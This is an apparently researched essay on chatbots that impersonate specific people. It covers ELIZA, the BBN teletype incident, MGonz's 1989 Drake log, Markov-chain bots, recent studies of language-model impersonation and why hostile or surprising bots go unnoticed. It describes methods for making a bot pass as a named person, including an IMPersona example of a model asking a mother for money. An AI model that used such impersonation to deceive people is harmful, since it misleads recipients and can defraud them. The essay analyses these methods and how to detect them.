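# Chatbots that impersonate specific people: how little it takes, and how they can be detected

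## What an impersonation bot is and what counts as convincing

An impersonation bot is a program that writes messages so that readers will take them for the words of a particular person. That person is the target, and whoever reads or answers the messages is the recipient. Writing under someone else's name is much older than computers, and until recently only a human could do it. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, trace the practice from medieval political forgeries to the cases of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, two British murder victims whose killers sent text messages in their names and copied their texting habits to mislead investigators.

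Suppose a text arrives in your usual thread with an old friend: "sorry, mad week!! still on for saturday?" The friend may have typed it, or someone else may have picked up the friend's unlocked phone. Since August 2026, a chatbot may also have written it. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that OpenAI has released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's old messages, draft replies and send them through Apple Messages. The user has to approve the installation, but nobody tells the people who receive the messages. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the user can check each message before it goes out or let the program send them automatically. If it was sent automatically, the text would come from your friend's real account, but your friend might never have read it.

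An unwarned recipient is someone who has no reason to expect that a program wrote the message. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*, citing earlier research, that people in casual exchanges believe by default that others are who they claim to be. A recipient who does wonder will ask whether their friend wrote the message, which is a narrower question than whether a human did.

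The friend in this example is both the target and the person running the program, but these are often different people. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the target from the creator who builds the model, the operator who uses it and the "interactor" who deals with it (here, the recipient). The paper covers a narrower class of program, trained on data from a specific individual to simulate that individual in new situations. It contrasts these models, which respond to whatever the other party does, with deepfakes, which usually present a fixed, precomputed performance. An impersonation bot, as defined here, also responds to the other party, but it need not be trained on the target's data, so the term includes a program that sends stock phrases under the target's name.

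### Any human, a kind of person, one person

An impersonation bot is a program that imitates one named individual. Other programs that pass for people imitate humans in general, and succeed if the reader believes a person is writing. Still others imitate a kind of person, such as a patient, a teenager or a troll (someone who joins a discussion under false pretences to start a fight).

*Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community*, Judith Donath's mid-1990s study of Usenet discussion groups, distinguishes category deception, which is pretending to be a certain kind of person, from impersonation, which is pretending to be a particular individual. In one case of category deception, a user called keffo claimed to be a girl in eighth grade and advised cat owners to spray hydrogen peroxide to stop their cats from clawing the furniture. Some readers attributed the cruel advice to a child's naivety,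 but keffo was a male university student. To be believed, he only had to match readers' idea of a thirteen-year-old, which many different sets of messages could have done. Someone who impersonates a named individual has to be consistent with that person's past, which some recipients remember.

The best-known test of machine imitation concerns humans in general rather than a specific person. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a party game in which an interrogator in a separate room puts questions to a man and a woman, receives typed answers and has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. The game therefore began as category deception, with a man passing as a woman, and the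 category widened to humans when the machine came in, because Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy would be to give the answers a man would naturally give. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. As Wellyanto and colleagues note, this prediction was separate from the test's criterion.

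In a modern Turing test, a judge exchanges text with a hidden partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) kept Turing's three-party design, with a judge, a human and a program. The judges, who were students and paid online participants, saw a split screen with the human on one side and the program on the other. They sent the first message to each and had five minutes. They then chose the one they thought was human, gave their confidence and wrote down a reason. The pass rate is the share of conversations after which the judge took the program for the human, so random guessing between the two partners gives a pass rate of 50%. Tests with a single partner have no such benchmark. In an earlier study by the same researchers, judges accepted human partners as human only 66% of the time, so a pass rate is hard to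 interpret without the rate for humans in the same test.

Jones and Bergen told their most successful programs to act like a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. When GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had those instructions, interrogators picked it over the real human 73% of the time. But the persona wasn't a specific person. The interrogators had never met either partner and had no earlier messages to compare, and in 61% of games they made small talk about the partner's day or job, where any plausible answer would do. The result therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4.5 could pass for a particular student in front of that student's friends.

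### How a reader tells who is writing

Donath read Usenet postings closely, looking for what readers could use to tell who had written them. One clue was the account name, which the posting software put at the top of every message and which often revealed more than a name. In one case, a self-described college junior with a rich father asked a motorcycle group whether a very powerful machine would make a good first bike. Several readers noticed that the message came from a commercial America Online address, not a university one, and decided that he was a troll. Another clue was the signature, a few lines at the end of the message with a job title, a joke or just a name.

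Another cue to identity was what Donath calls voice, the style and manner of the text. Donath borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the expressions people give, such as "I am female", and those they give off without fully intending to, which are harder to control. One mailing list warned newcomers about a notorious member. He kept changing his address, but they could recognise him by his dense rants and favourite words like "pseudospoofing".

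Between friends, the strongest clue to identity is probably shared knowledge, the things that writer and reader both know. Donath doesn't give it a separate heading, but it runs through the examples. To get a membership number in the motorcycle group's mock club, for instance, an applicant had to know who was who. When Wellyanto and colleagues designed a game in which people had to tell a friend from an impostor, they set a fixed topic for the chat, because a question like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would have made the game trivial.

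Donath uses a distinction from biology to explain why some of these clues deserve more trust than others. An assessment signal takes a lot of effort or resources to produce, and producing it depends on having the trait it indicates. Only a healthy stag, for example, can carry huge antlers. A conventional signal is linked to the trait only by custom, like a T-shirt that says "Powerlifter", which a weak man can buy as easily as a strong one. A signature is conventional, since anyone can type it. The account name used to be much closer to an assessment signal, because faking it took real technical knowledge, but that changed when newer programs let users enter any name and address they liked. Checking a signal can also be risky. Somebody who challenges the man in the T-shirt to a fight may find that he really is a powerlifter, and a recipient who demands that a friend prove her identity risks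 offending her.

A bot's operator can supply the account and the signature without imitating anyone's style. Donath found that a surprising number of forged postings relied only on signing the target's name, with no attempt at the target's style and no change to the header, and that they worked surprisingly often. Some readers ignored the header, and others saw the forgery only when a later message quoted it without the header. In another case, somebody posted an anti-Semitic letter from a terminal where a new user had forgotten to log off, so it came from the user's genuine account. The Messages plugin also lets a program use a person's genuine account, but with that person's permission.

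Shared knowledge is harder to get, but a program with access to old messages has some of it. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) includes a message in which a language model, impersonating a particular person, asks that person's mother for help with medical bills after a car crash. The model also apologizes for the car, which both parents had helped to buy the year before. That detail proves only that the writer has seen the family's messages or a summary of them, but a mother would naturally take it as proof that her child wrote the message.

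### How the programs produce text

A script is a program that matches patterns in the last message and returns prepared phrases, following rules written by its author. One rule might match "I am" followed by anything and return "since when are you" followed by the same words. Another might match "football" and return a fixed complaint about the referee. When no rule fits, the script returns a stock remark such as "whatever". ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, was a script. To make a script imitate a target, somebody has to notice the target's pet phrases and add them by hand.

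A Markov chain generates text by picking each word at random from those that followed the previous one or few words in a sample text. If the target's old messages contain "see you" four times, followed three times by "later" and once by "there", the program will follow "see you" with "later" with probability 3/4 and "there" with probability 1/4. It then moves along by one word and picks again. Every short run of words in the output therefore comes from the target's own messages, misspellings included, but the method does nothing to keep longer stretches coherent. The recipient's message doesn't affect the output unless the programmer makes the chain start from one of its words.

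Today's chatbots run on language models, which are programs trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Like a Markov chain, a language model produces text by repeated prediction. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. It computes these probabilities with a network of adjustable numbers called parameters, which training sets so that the real continuations of the training texts come out as likely. Unlike a Markov chain, it can base its prediction on the whole conversation so far and can handle word sequences that never occur in its training text. Developers usually train chat models further to be helpful, which tends to leave them with a polite assistant's manner that anyone making an impersonation bot has to remove.

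One way is prompting, which means giving the model instructions and samples of the target's writing without changing the model itself. The samples and the conversation form one text, which the model continues. Shi and colleagues gave their prompted models a hand-picked chat excerpt of 15 to 38 messages. Wellyanto and colleagues supplied a personality profile, notes on style and a short autobiography. They also used retrieval, in which a search program found the passages in the target's message archive closest in meaning to the current conversation and added them to the prompt before each reply. Gupta and Ishihara studied only prompting because they expect wrongdoers to prefer cheap methods that take little skill.

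Fine-tuning means training a language model further on the target's own messages. The operator splits the archive into examples, each pairing a conversation up to some point with the reply the target actually sent. Training on these examples adjusts the model's parameters to make those replies more probable in their contexts. Often the operator uses a technique known as LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Fine-tuning can teach the model habits that are hard to describe in an instruction, such as how long the target's replies usually are.

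### Convincing to whom

"Convincing" can mean at least three things, depending on the judge.

An impersonation bot may fool strangers or people who know the target. Strangers can judge only whether a message sounds human and perhaps whether it fits a short description of the target. Friends and relatives can also compare it with years of the target's messages and with facts that appear in no description. In tests on acquaintances, the pass rate is therefore the share of conversations after which the judge believed the partner was the target.

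The remaining standard is that the bot fools authorship verification software, which decides whether two texts were written by the same person. In the version that Gupta and Ishihara use, an imitation succeeds if its measured distance in style from the target's real text falls below a threshold chosen to separate same-author pairs from different-author pairs as well as possible. Such software can detect patterns in wording that a friend would never consciously notice, but it doesn't check whether the bot gets facts about the target right, such as whether they own a car.

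An imitation that convinces strangers may not convince friends. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) mixed one volunteer's answers to a set of questions with answers from several language-model imitations, then asked people to rank them by how likely they were to come from the volunteer. Five strangers who had read a basic profile of the volunteer ranked some of the imitations first more often than the real answers. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real answers first most often. The study had very few judges and only one volunteer, but both groups followed the same procedure, and familiarity with the volunteer is the obvious explanation for the difference.

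Neither friends nor software are always harder to fool, though. A message that matches the target's punctuation exactly but gets their sister's name wrong could get past the software and fail with any friend. The message "Can you call me?" could fool a parent, and it is too short for the software to measure much.

Suspicion also makes a difference, whoever the judge is. Participants in these experiments are looking for a fake because the researchers have asked them to, but the recipient of the message about Saturday isn't looking for one. Some of the Usenet readers who fell for a bare typed name presumably knew the target's postings quite well, and might have spotted the forgery at once if anyone had told them to look for it.

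## Early programs that were mistaken for people: the code and the transcripts

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published the first description of his chatbot ELIZA in January 1966. The user typed a sentence on an electric typewriter connected to a distant computer, and the program typed its reply on the same typewriter. The rules for the replies were in a separate file, which anyone could rewrite. The best-known file, DOCTOR, made the program reply in the manner of a psychotherapist.

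### ELIZA's rules

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that begins by reading a sentence from left to right and looking up each word in a list of keywords. Each keyword has a rank, and a higher-ranked keyword replaces a lower-ranked one found earlier in the sentence. Each keyword also has templates, which are sequences of fixed words with gaps between them, and each template has one or more rules for building a reply.

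Weizenbaum's example is "It seems that you hate me". One template matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me", so it splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The recipe drops the first piece, changes "you" to "I" and "me" to "you", and adds a stock opening to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program doesn't use the meaning of "hate", so "It seems that you photograph me" would come back as "What makes you think I photograph you". According to *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024), the swap comes first in Weizenbaum's actual rule file, and the templates are written to match the swapped sentence.

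The program also cuts sentences at commas and full stops and works on only one piece. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." Because there is no keyword before the comma, the program drops "Well", swaps the pronouns in the rest and returns "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". When a sentence has no keyword, the program returns either a remark that would fit anything or a reply built from something the user typed earlier. Near the end of the same conversation, the user types "Bullies", and ELIZA returns a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend, which reads as if it came from a therapist who has been listening carefully.

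Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and the reply is "Tell me about boats", you assume the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that they have never heard of boats. Weizenbaum saw that users credit the speaker with knowledge and intentions whether or not the speaker has any.

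It is hard to say how many people took ELIZA for a human. Weizenbaum reported that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that it wasn't human, but he gave no number. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret the program's replies, and never meant to build a conversation partner. One experiment Weizenbaum had in mind would have let subjects believe that a human was typing in another room.

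Weizenbaum's own code for ELIZA was missing for about fifty years, until Shrager found it in 2021. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) lists several features from the 1966 article that the recovered version lacks. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital also ran ELIZA in the 1960s, with a rule file called YapYap. That file and their subjects' transcripts later turned up in the papers of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. According to Shrager, the file reproduces those conversations exactly.

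### The vice president and the teletype

Most of ELIZA's users knew they were taking part in some kind of experiment. The best-known exception was a vice president of Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research and consulting company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He thought he was talking to Daniel Bobrow, who worked on artificial intelligence at BBN and is the source of the story.

As Bobrow tells it in *A Turing Test Passed*, the vice president came into the computer room at about nine on a Saturday morning, hoping to use the machine for a demonstration. He was in charge of selling Telcomp, BBN's commercial computing service. He found a note on the teletype (a typewriter that sent and received text over a wire) with instructions to type all messages there and end them with a period. Somebody had just got a version of DOCTOR running and had left the note for its users. The vice president knew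 that Bobrow often used the computer, and took the note to mean this teletype was connected to the one in Bobrow's home.

So he typed a question about that morning, and the program asked why he wanted to know. He explained that he might be able to make some additional Telcomp sales. The program replied, "Why aren't you sure?", which looks like a stock answer to the word "might". He said that his customers had never seen the system, and the program asked whether this meant very much to him. When he typed that this was ridiculous, the program asked what he meant by saying that this was ridiculous. Finally he asked whether there was a reason he couldn't use the computer, and the program told him to say more about his "perspective customers". It had copied the phrase from one of his messages several turns earlier, including his mistake of typing "perspective" for "prospective".

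The vice president then asked Bobrow to phone him but forgot the period that marked the end of a message, so the program kept waiting and printed nothing. He took the silence for another snub, rang Bobrow at home and woke him. "Why are you being so snotty to me?" he asked. Bobrow had no idea what he was talking about. When the vice president angrily read out the conversation, Bobrow could only laugh. It took him a while to persuade his colleague that the computer had written the replies.

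Nobody had set out to impersonate Bobrow. The program contained none of his phrases and no facts about him, and the note only explained how to use it. The vice president assumed the replies came from Bobrow because he believed Bobrow was at the other end of the line, much as Donath's Usenet readers identified a writer by a signature that anyone could have typed. As a colleague, he could compare the replies with the Bobrow he knew, but he concluded that Bobrow was in a bad mood.

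Bobrow's account gives the day of the week but not the year. The program on the teletype was probably a version of DOCTOR that Bernie Cosell, a programmer at BBN, wrote in the programming language LISP after reading Weizenbaum's article, though Bobrow doesn't confirm this. If so, the incident can't be earlier than 1966, the date that *eliza clones*, a web page on ELIZA's descendants, gives for a paper tape of Cosell's program. The Computer History Museum's catalogue gives the date 1967 for Bobrow's *How ELIZA Passed the Turing Test*, presumably the same story. That leaves 1966 or 1967, and 1966 fits better with a program that someone had only just got working.

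### MGonz: an ELIZA with bad manners

The second well-known case is documented by its source code and a log with the time of every message, while the BBN incident is known from a retelling and a partial dialogue. In 1987 Mark Humphrys, a computer science student at University College Dublin, wrote his own ELIZA in LISP and replaced the therapist's sympathy with insults, boredom and prying questions. He recalls in *How my program passed the Turing Test* (Humphrys, 2008) that fellow students liked it better than the usual therapist, but they always knew it was a program because they had to start it themselves.

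That changed in February 1989, when Humphrys connected the program to his account on BITNET, a network that linked universities around the world. Users of BITNET could send each other short messages that appeared on the screen at once. A popular program called CHATDISC worked as an answering machine for people who had logged off: it saved incoming messages and could send back a line such as "Back in 2 hours". Humphrys changed his copy so that it passed each message to his chatbot, now called MGonz, and sent back whatever the chatbot produced. Anyone who wrote to him while he was away would therefore get an answer from his own account, and nothing in the answer explained where it came from. (Every reply did start with an asterisk, for technical reasons.)

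The rules in the source code that Humphrys published as *MGonz* are short enough to follow by hand. Some check only the first word of a message. If it is "yes", the program replies "i dont believe it", and if it is "no", the program replies "ah go on say yes". Another rule matches "you are" followed by any text and copies that text into one of seven frames, such as "i know i am ... dont rub it in". Unlike ELIZA, the program doesn't swap the pronouns in the text it copies. Other rules use lists of topic words, so "kids", "baby" or "young" can trigger "do you regret your childhood".

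For most messages, the program tries twenty of these lists and sentence patterns in shuffled order and uses the first that fits. If none fits, it picks from sixteen stock remarks, including "what are you talking about", "ah type something interesting or shut up" and "ok thats it im not talking to you any more".

If the name "mark" appeared anywhere in a message, MGonz could answer with one of four replies that referred to Humphrys as somebody else, such as "mark isnt here and hes left me to deal with cretins like you". This makes it an odd impersonation bot, because it replied from Humphrys's account to people who were writing to him, but denied being him when they asked for him by name.

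MGonz also had no memory between messages, so only the human could keep a conversation on one subject. For each message, the answering program made a fresh copy of the LISP file, added a line containing the first fifty characters of the message, ran the file and picked the reply out of the printed result.

### An hour and a half with a stranger

On 2 May 1989, someone at Drake University in Iowa wrote to Humphrys's account. Humphrys never found out who he was, but thinks they may have met in an online chat room or had a mutual friend from one. The log that Humphrys published as *The Full Conversation* runs from 20:12 to 21:39.

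The stranger was looking for Mark, so he typed "mark?" and got the line about cretins. He asked whether it was Mark, yes or no, gave his own name and got the same line again. "You already said that so who are you?" he wrote, and the program told him to go to the bar. For a while he seems to have thought he was talking to an unpleasant friend of Mark's, whom he called "the cretin keeper". Thirteen minutes in, he asked, "are there two people on your username?"

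He noticed nearly everything that was wrong with the replies. He complained that the same phrases were repeated, quoted one of them with its asterisk, and objected that his partner never stayed on a subject. Fourteen times that evening, the program sent a message saying it wasn't talking to him any more, and each time it answered his next message. Less than twenty minutes after he started, he wrote, "You sound like a goddamn robot that repeats everything." He meant this as an insult, because he believed he was talking to a person who had the phrases stored. He asked whether "all these silly sayings" were on "some sort of control", and was still considering the idea more than an hour later. His last message suggested that his partner typed slowly and so had the sayings "on command". Humphrys calls this the theory of the hot-keys, single keys that would each send a whole phrase.

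The theory was plausible. In 1989, a student with a few phrases saved on his function keys would have been more common than a program that answered personal messages. The user had no reason to expect a program, so he continued to believe he was talking to a person and changed only his explanation for the person's odd behavior.

In November 1991 the Boston Computer Museum held the first Loebner contest, a public Turing test with restricted topics. Rose-Ann San Martino, one of the judges, said in an interview after the contest that the programs gave themselves away by repeating their answers and not answering the questions (Seibel, 1992, *Turing Test, Etc*). The man at Drake had complained of the same faults two years earlier, but he drew a different conclusion because he wasn't looking for a machine.

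The program also benefited from luck. Late in the conversation he demanded, "why don't you type something new", and the program replied, "paris is a beautiful city". This had nothing to do with his request, but he was impressed and wrote, "o'my he said something different." The program's list of holiday words included New York, stored as two separate words, so it treated any message containing "new" as being about travel. His question about two people on one username had gone wrong in the same way. The program's list of sexual words included a two-word phrase ending in "there", which was also split, so "are there two people" triggered a question about his private life. He answered it, took offence when the program's reply expressed disbelief, and kept returning to the subject for most of the evening. Humphrys points out that the program would have dropped the subject at once.

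Other coincidences made the program seem human. One of its stock remarks began with "jesus" as an oath, and after seeing it several times, the stranger asked how his partner knew that his name was Jesus. "Jesus" was on the list of religious words, so the program answered "do you believe in a god", and the stranger replied that he was God's son and hoped he believed. Read alone, those three lines look like two people joking with each other.

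He took even the program's errors for human failings. At 21:23 he called his partner a "really boring pea-brain" and then mentioned an honors school. The fifty-character limit cut his message off in the middle of the word "were", and the "you are" rule returned the fragment with its usual ending: "i thought you we dont rub it in". He objected that the sentence made no sense, then asked how anyone who couldn't write a proper sentence had got into an honors school.

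By then, after an hour of quarrelling, the stranger had also gone back to believing he was talking to Mark. He had asked "mhumph are you alive?", apparently using the account name, and near the end he wrote that "little markie seems to be getting mad". The program had told him at the start that Mark wasn't in, and it had never imitated Mark, but its messages came from Mark's account.

The code has a list of computing words, including "computer" and "machine", and four of the seven replies attached to that list state that the writer is a computer. One of them is "have you any idea how boring it is being a stupid computer". "Robot", the word he used, isn't on the list. If he had written that his partner sounded like a goddamn machine, he would quite likely have received one of those four replies, though he might well have taken it for one more silly saying.

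The Drake log is more trustworthy than most such records because the program's code is public. Humphrys could have faked the log or joined the conversation himself. He was able to insert his own messages among the program's from another machine, and he once teased a friend that way until the friend asked "is this a ghost i'm talking to". Humphrys notes that someone talking to a program over a network can't tell whether a human is secretly helping it. But all the replies in this log correspond to phrases and frames in the source, except for a bare "nil", LISP's sign for an empty result, which the stranger received twice without remarking on it.

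### People who knew Humphrys, and people who knew about the program

Humphrys didn't think MGonz could pass for him with people he knew. Even if they expected to reach him and had heard nothing about a program, he writes, "they knew me, and so would know these were not my replies". He concluded that a proper trial needed strangers who hadn't heard about the program.

This is a sensible guess, but he never tested it, and the fragments of other conversations that Humphrys printed are less clear. One friend greeted him as "Marcus maximus" and got "hello little man how are you". The friend replied that he wasn't a little man but was very well, and asked where Humphrys was, hoping it wasn't the science block. For those few lines, at least, he took the program for Humphrys. A student who greets a friend in mock Latin may expect some rudeness back, and may have been playing along.

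The computing centre's staff didn't expect to be talking to a program. Humphrys had given MGonz a list of staff to ignore, but a missing space in the list let one name through. That man had found a message from Humphrys asking, "were you looking for me", and replied that he had been, "when you had all those t-discs". MGonz told him that it had never been "when you had all those t discs" and asked what it was like. Humphrys was watching from another machine and logged in as fast as he could to cover up what had happened. By his account the man was baffled, but there is no sign that he suspected a program. In December 1989 the system operator ordered Humphrys to log off, and MGonz replied "what are you talking about", followed by an insult.

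Most of Humphrys's friends had heard about MGonz. They typed silly things to see what would happen, and their conversations were short and, he thought, too dull to print. One of them traded a few insults with the program and then typed a message meant for Humphrys: "this program is very good mark you rat head".

The same thing happened when another programmer put MGonz on a web page in 1998, where visitors knew from the start that they were typing to a machine. One visitor wrote "you are simply responding to stimuli", and the "you are" rule put his words into one of its frames. He sent the same sentence twice more and got a different frame each time. In his fourth message he concluded, "You are a defective program." The same rule had kept the man at Drake arguing, but this visitor had a suspicion to test. Some web visitors still lost their tempers, but Humphrys says none of them stayed for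 an hour and a half.

Humphrys attributes the length of the Drake conversation to surprise and the program's aggression, and he found the same combination of surprise and a strong personality in later bots. AOLiza, which started in 2000, answered people on AOL's Instant Messenger who didn't know they were writing to an ELIZA program, which displeased AOL. Jenny18, by Jake Kaufman, posed as a flirtatious young woman in public chat rooms in 2001 and 2002, and many of the men who wrote to it seem never to have doubted that she was real. Kaufman, whose background was in music, told Humphrys that realistic replies mattered more than clever algorithms, and that people mostly write in short utterances, so he had written 500 versions of "Huh?" and "I don't understand". Jenny18 imitated a type of person rather than a specific individual.

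### Markov chains: copying and inventing

A Markov chain builds its lines from a sample text, so the programmer doesn't have to write them by hand. Even a very small sample shows that the output depends heavily on how many preceding words the chain uses to pick the next one.

Suppose that an irritable member of a discussion group has posted three messages:

- you never read the link
- you never read the rules
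- you never answer the question

With a memory of one word, the chain chooses each word based only on the one before it. "You" is always followed by "never". "Never" is followed by "read" in two messages and by "answer" in one, so the chain picks "read" with probability 2/3 and "answer" with probability 1/3. Both verbs lead to "the", which is followed once each by "link", "rules" and "question". Each of these three words therefore has probability 1/3, whichever verb came before "the".

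The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its choices. "You never read the question" requires choosing "read" (2/3) and then "question" (1/3), so its probability is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. The poster never wrote that sentence, though he easily might have.

A chain with a memory of two words picks the next word based on "read the" instead of just "the". In the sample, "read the" leads to "link" or "rules", and "answer the" leads only to "question". The first choice is still between "read" and "answer", but after that the chain can only finish a sentence that the poster wrote.

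| Sentence | In the sample? | Probability with one-word memory | Probability with two-word memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| you never read the link | yes | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| you never read the rules | yes | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| you never answer the question | yes | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| you never read the question | no | 2/9 | 0 |
| you never answer the link | no | 1/9 | 0 |
| you never answer the rules | no | 1/9 | 0 |

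With one-word memory, 4/9 of the output is new. Half of that is the plausible complaint about not reading the question, and the other half is nonsense that accuses people of failing to answer links and rules. With two-word memory, none of the output is new, so the nonsense disappears too.

A longer sample eases the problem because it gives the same two words more continuations. If the poster had also written "did you even read the question", then "read the" would have three continuations, and a chain with two-word memory that started from "you never" could produce "you never read the question", again with probability 2/9. But longer runs of words rarely recur in anybody's messages, so each extra word of memory brings the chain closer to copying them word for word. A single person's archive runs out of alternative continuations much sooner than a whole discussion group's.

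Both ends of this trade-off cause problems for an impersonation bot. A sentence copied from the target's messages is in character, but someone who has read those messages may remember it. A new sentence may be gibberish. The chain also doesn't use the recipient's messages as input, so it is better suited to making announcements than to holding conversations.

Usenet suited a Markov chain program because a posting to a discussion group doesn't have to answer anyone. In 1984 the members of net.singles, a group for single people, began to see postings by "Mark V. Shaney", a pun on "Markov chain". Rob Pike designed the system, Bruce Ellis programmed it and Don P. Mitchell wrote the Markov chain code, which he first demonstrated on the *Tao Te Ching*. For the postings, they used text from the group's own messages. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) quotes Wikipedia,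 which says that the program used a chain with two-word memory and that many readers thought a real person had written these quirky and "sometimes uncannily topical" posts. The posts were topical because the program reused the words of people discussing being single.

Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log post, doubts that the method was quite so simple. He points out that statistical models of text in the mid-1980s usually relied on Good-Turing estimates and didn't just pick from a table of what had occurred. Such estimates set aside a little probability for sequences that never appear in the sample, so even a program with two-word memory could sometimes have followed two words with a third that never came next in the sample. Whichever method it used, Mark V. Shaney didn't imitate a specific person. It mixed the sentences of many people and signed them with the name of someone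 who didn't exist, so no reader could have known him well enough to notice when the writing didn't sound like him.

In the 2010s hobbyists used the method to imitate individuals, feeding one person's tweets into a Markov chain and posting the output from a separate account, often one with "ebooks" in its name. Unlike ELIZA or MGonz, these bots built their sentences from that person's own words. For most of that decade tweets were limited to 140 characters, which left little room for a sentence to become incoherent. But the bots were open parodies, and people followed them because it was funny to see a friend or a celebrity imitated slightly wrong, so they don't show whether anybody would have mistaken one for the real person.

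### Counting the people who weren't fooled

In a short 1962 article about a program for a board game, Weizenbaum suggested, rather sourly, measuring the success of anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on. Shrager quotes the passage as evidence of Weizenbaum's low opinion of the field, but the formula is reasonable. The old records include times but not the percentage fooled. The man at Drake went 87 minutes without catching on, and Humphrys kept that log carefully because he realised at the time that it was special. He writes that a number of friends and strangers ran into MGonz without warning and backed off immediately, but he doesn't say how many.

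Stories also become more dramatic with retelling. By 1992, the vice president in Seibel's version was threatening to fire the person at the other end of the teletype, which he doesn't do in Bobrow's. In both versions a man mistakes ELIZA for a person, and there is no good reason to doubt that this happened. One case is enough to prove that a program of this kind can be mistaken for a person.

Calculating how often a program fools people requires a group counted in advance, and Seibel mentions one. Forty people answered a newspaper advertisement for the 1991 Loebner contest, and the organisers invited them to an interview where they typed to ELIZA for a few minutes. The program ran on a laptop with no wires coming out of it. When asked afterwards whether they had been talking to a human or a computer, more than half of the applicants said a human. This figure is far more worrying than anything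 in the MGonz log, although the applicants had no particular person in mind.

There is no such figure for people who expected a particular friend. Someone who recognizes a bot seldom says so. He usually just stops typing, so his log looks the same as that of someone who was called away. For example, the friend who asked Humphrys whether he was in the science block may have recognized the bot a moment later, or he may have gone there to look for him.

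## Why an insulting or evasive manner makes a program harder to spot

The man at Drake noticed that his partner repeated itself and ignored his questions, but he still argued with it for an hour and a half. The insults could have made the program harder to spot in at least five ways. Some would apply to any insulting program, while others depend on who the recipient is and what they expect.

### Five things an insult can do

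An insult only has to respond to the last message. When two people are arranging dinner, a sensible tenth message depends on which day they chose and which restaurants they have ruled out. In a quarrel, "look who's talking" works as the tenth message or the fortieth. Brian Christian makes this argument in *The Most Human Human* (2011), where he treats abuse as conversation without context. A program's lack of memory therefore matters little when it is rude. Humphrys recalls that his classmates wrote ELIZA programs with memories and far better sentence analysis, but kept the usual bland replies. He worked only on the replies.

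Insults also provoke emotions, and someone who is angry or embarrassed pays less attention to who is writing. Humphrys thinks this happened at Drake, where the man was so busy defending his sex life that he took back part of what he had claimed. Humphrys adds that this only works in private, because no judge at the Loebner contest would discuss his sex life if he knew the other judges would read it. Other emotions may work too. Jenny18 flirted with the men who wrote to it, and they were at least as unguarded as the man at Drake.

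People can also attribute bad replies to bad character. Popular Science's *Did A Chatbot Really Pass The Turing Test?* says MGonz succeeded because anyone who noticed something wrong would blame an obnoxious person, not a computer. A hostile correspondent who keeps sending the same sentence may just be trying to annoy you, while the same behavior from a friendly one would be very strange.

Hostility also gives a program an excuse for not answering. If you ask a friendly partner to multiply 17 by 23, a wrong answer looks odd and an instant right answer looks mechanical. A hostile program can avoid both problems by replying, "Do your own homework."

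Finally, people may expect machines to be polite and so take rudeness as evidence of a human. This explanation fits today's chatbots better than MGonz, since the man at Drake had probably never used a chatbot.

### How much of the effect is surprise

Humphrys considers surprise as crucial as the insults, and a small calculation shows why the two are hard to tell apart. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. You multiply the odds that your partner is a program by how likely the evidence would be from a program, divided by how likely it would be from a person.

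Suppose an unwarned recipient puts the odds that their partner is a program at 1 to 1,000, while a judge in a Turing test puts them at 1 to 1. Both notice that their partner keeps repeating the same phrases. Suppose this repetition is 100 times as likely from a program as from a person if the partner is friendly, but only 10 times as likely if the partner is hostile, because hostile people repeat themselves too. The last row of the table also assumes that the recipient believes people are ten times as likely as programs to be hostile. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

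| Evidence so far | Unwarned recipient: probability of a program | Turing test judge: probability of a program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 50% |
| A friendly partner repeats phrases | 9% | 99% |
| A hostile partner repeats phrases | 1% | 91% |
| The same, and the recipient believes programs are rarely hostile | 0.1% | 50% |

The unwarned recipient never puts the chance that the partner is a program above 9%, even when the partner is friendly. A long conversation with such a person is therefore weak evidence that insults helped, because a polite program with the same faults might also have gone undetected. DOCTOR went undetected at BBN with replies that were evasive but not abusive. The judge is much harder to fool. Bad character alone lowers the judge's estimate only to 91%, and the judge must also believe that machines are polite for it to return to 50%.

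One visitor to a later web version of MGonz knew it was a program and wanted material for a newspaper column. When it insulted him, as it did other visitors, he wrote, "you are a rude robot." Its rudeness gave him no reason to think he was talking to a person.

In 2016 a Twitter bot called @arguetron drew hostile users into long arguments, even though its name hinted at what it was. The hostility came from the users, which fits the idea that angry people don't stop to check whether they're talking to a program. But people who start arguments on Twitter are also the most likely to continue them, so we can't conclude from this case that anger made anyone worse at recognising a program.

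### PARRY, the suspicious patient

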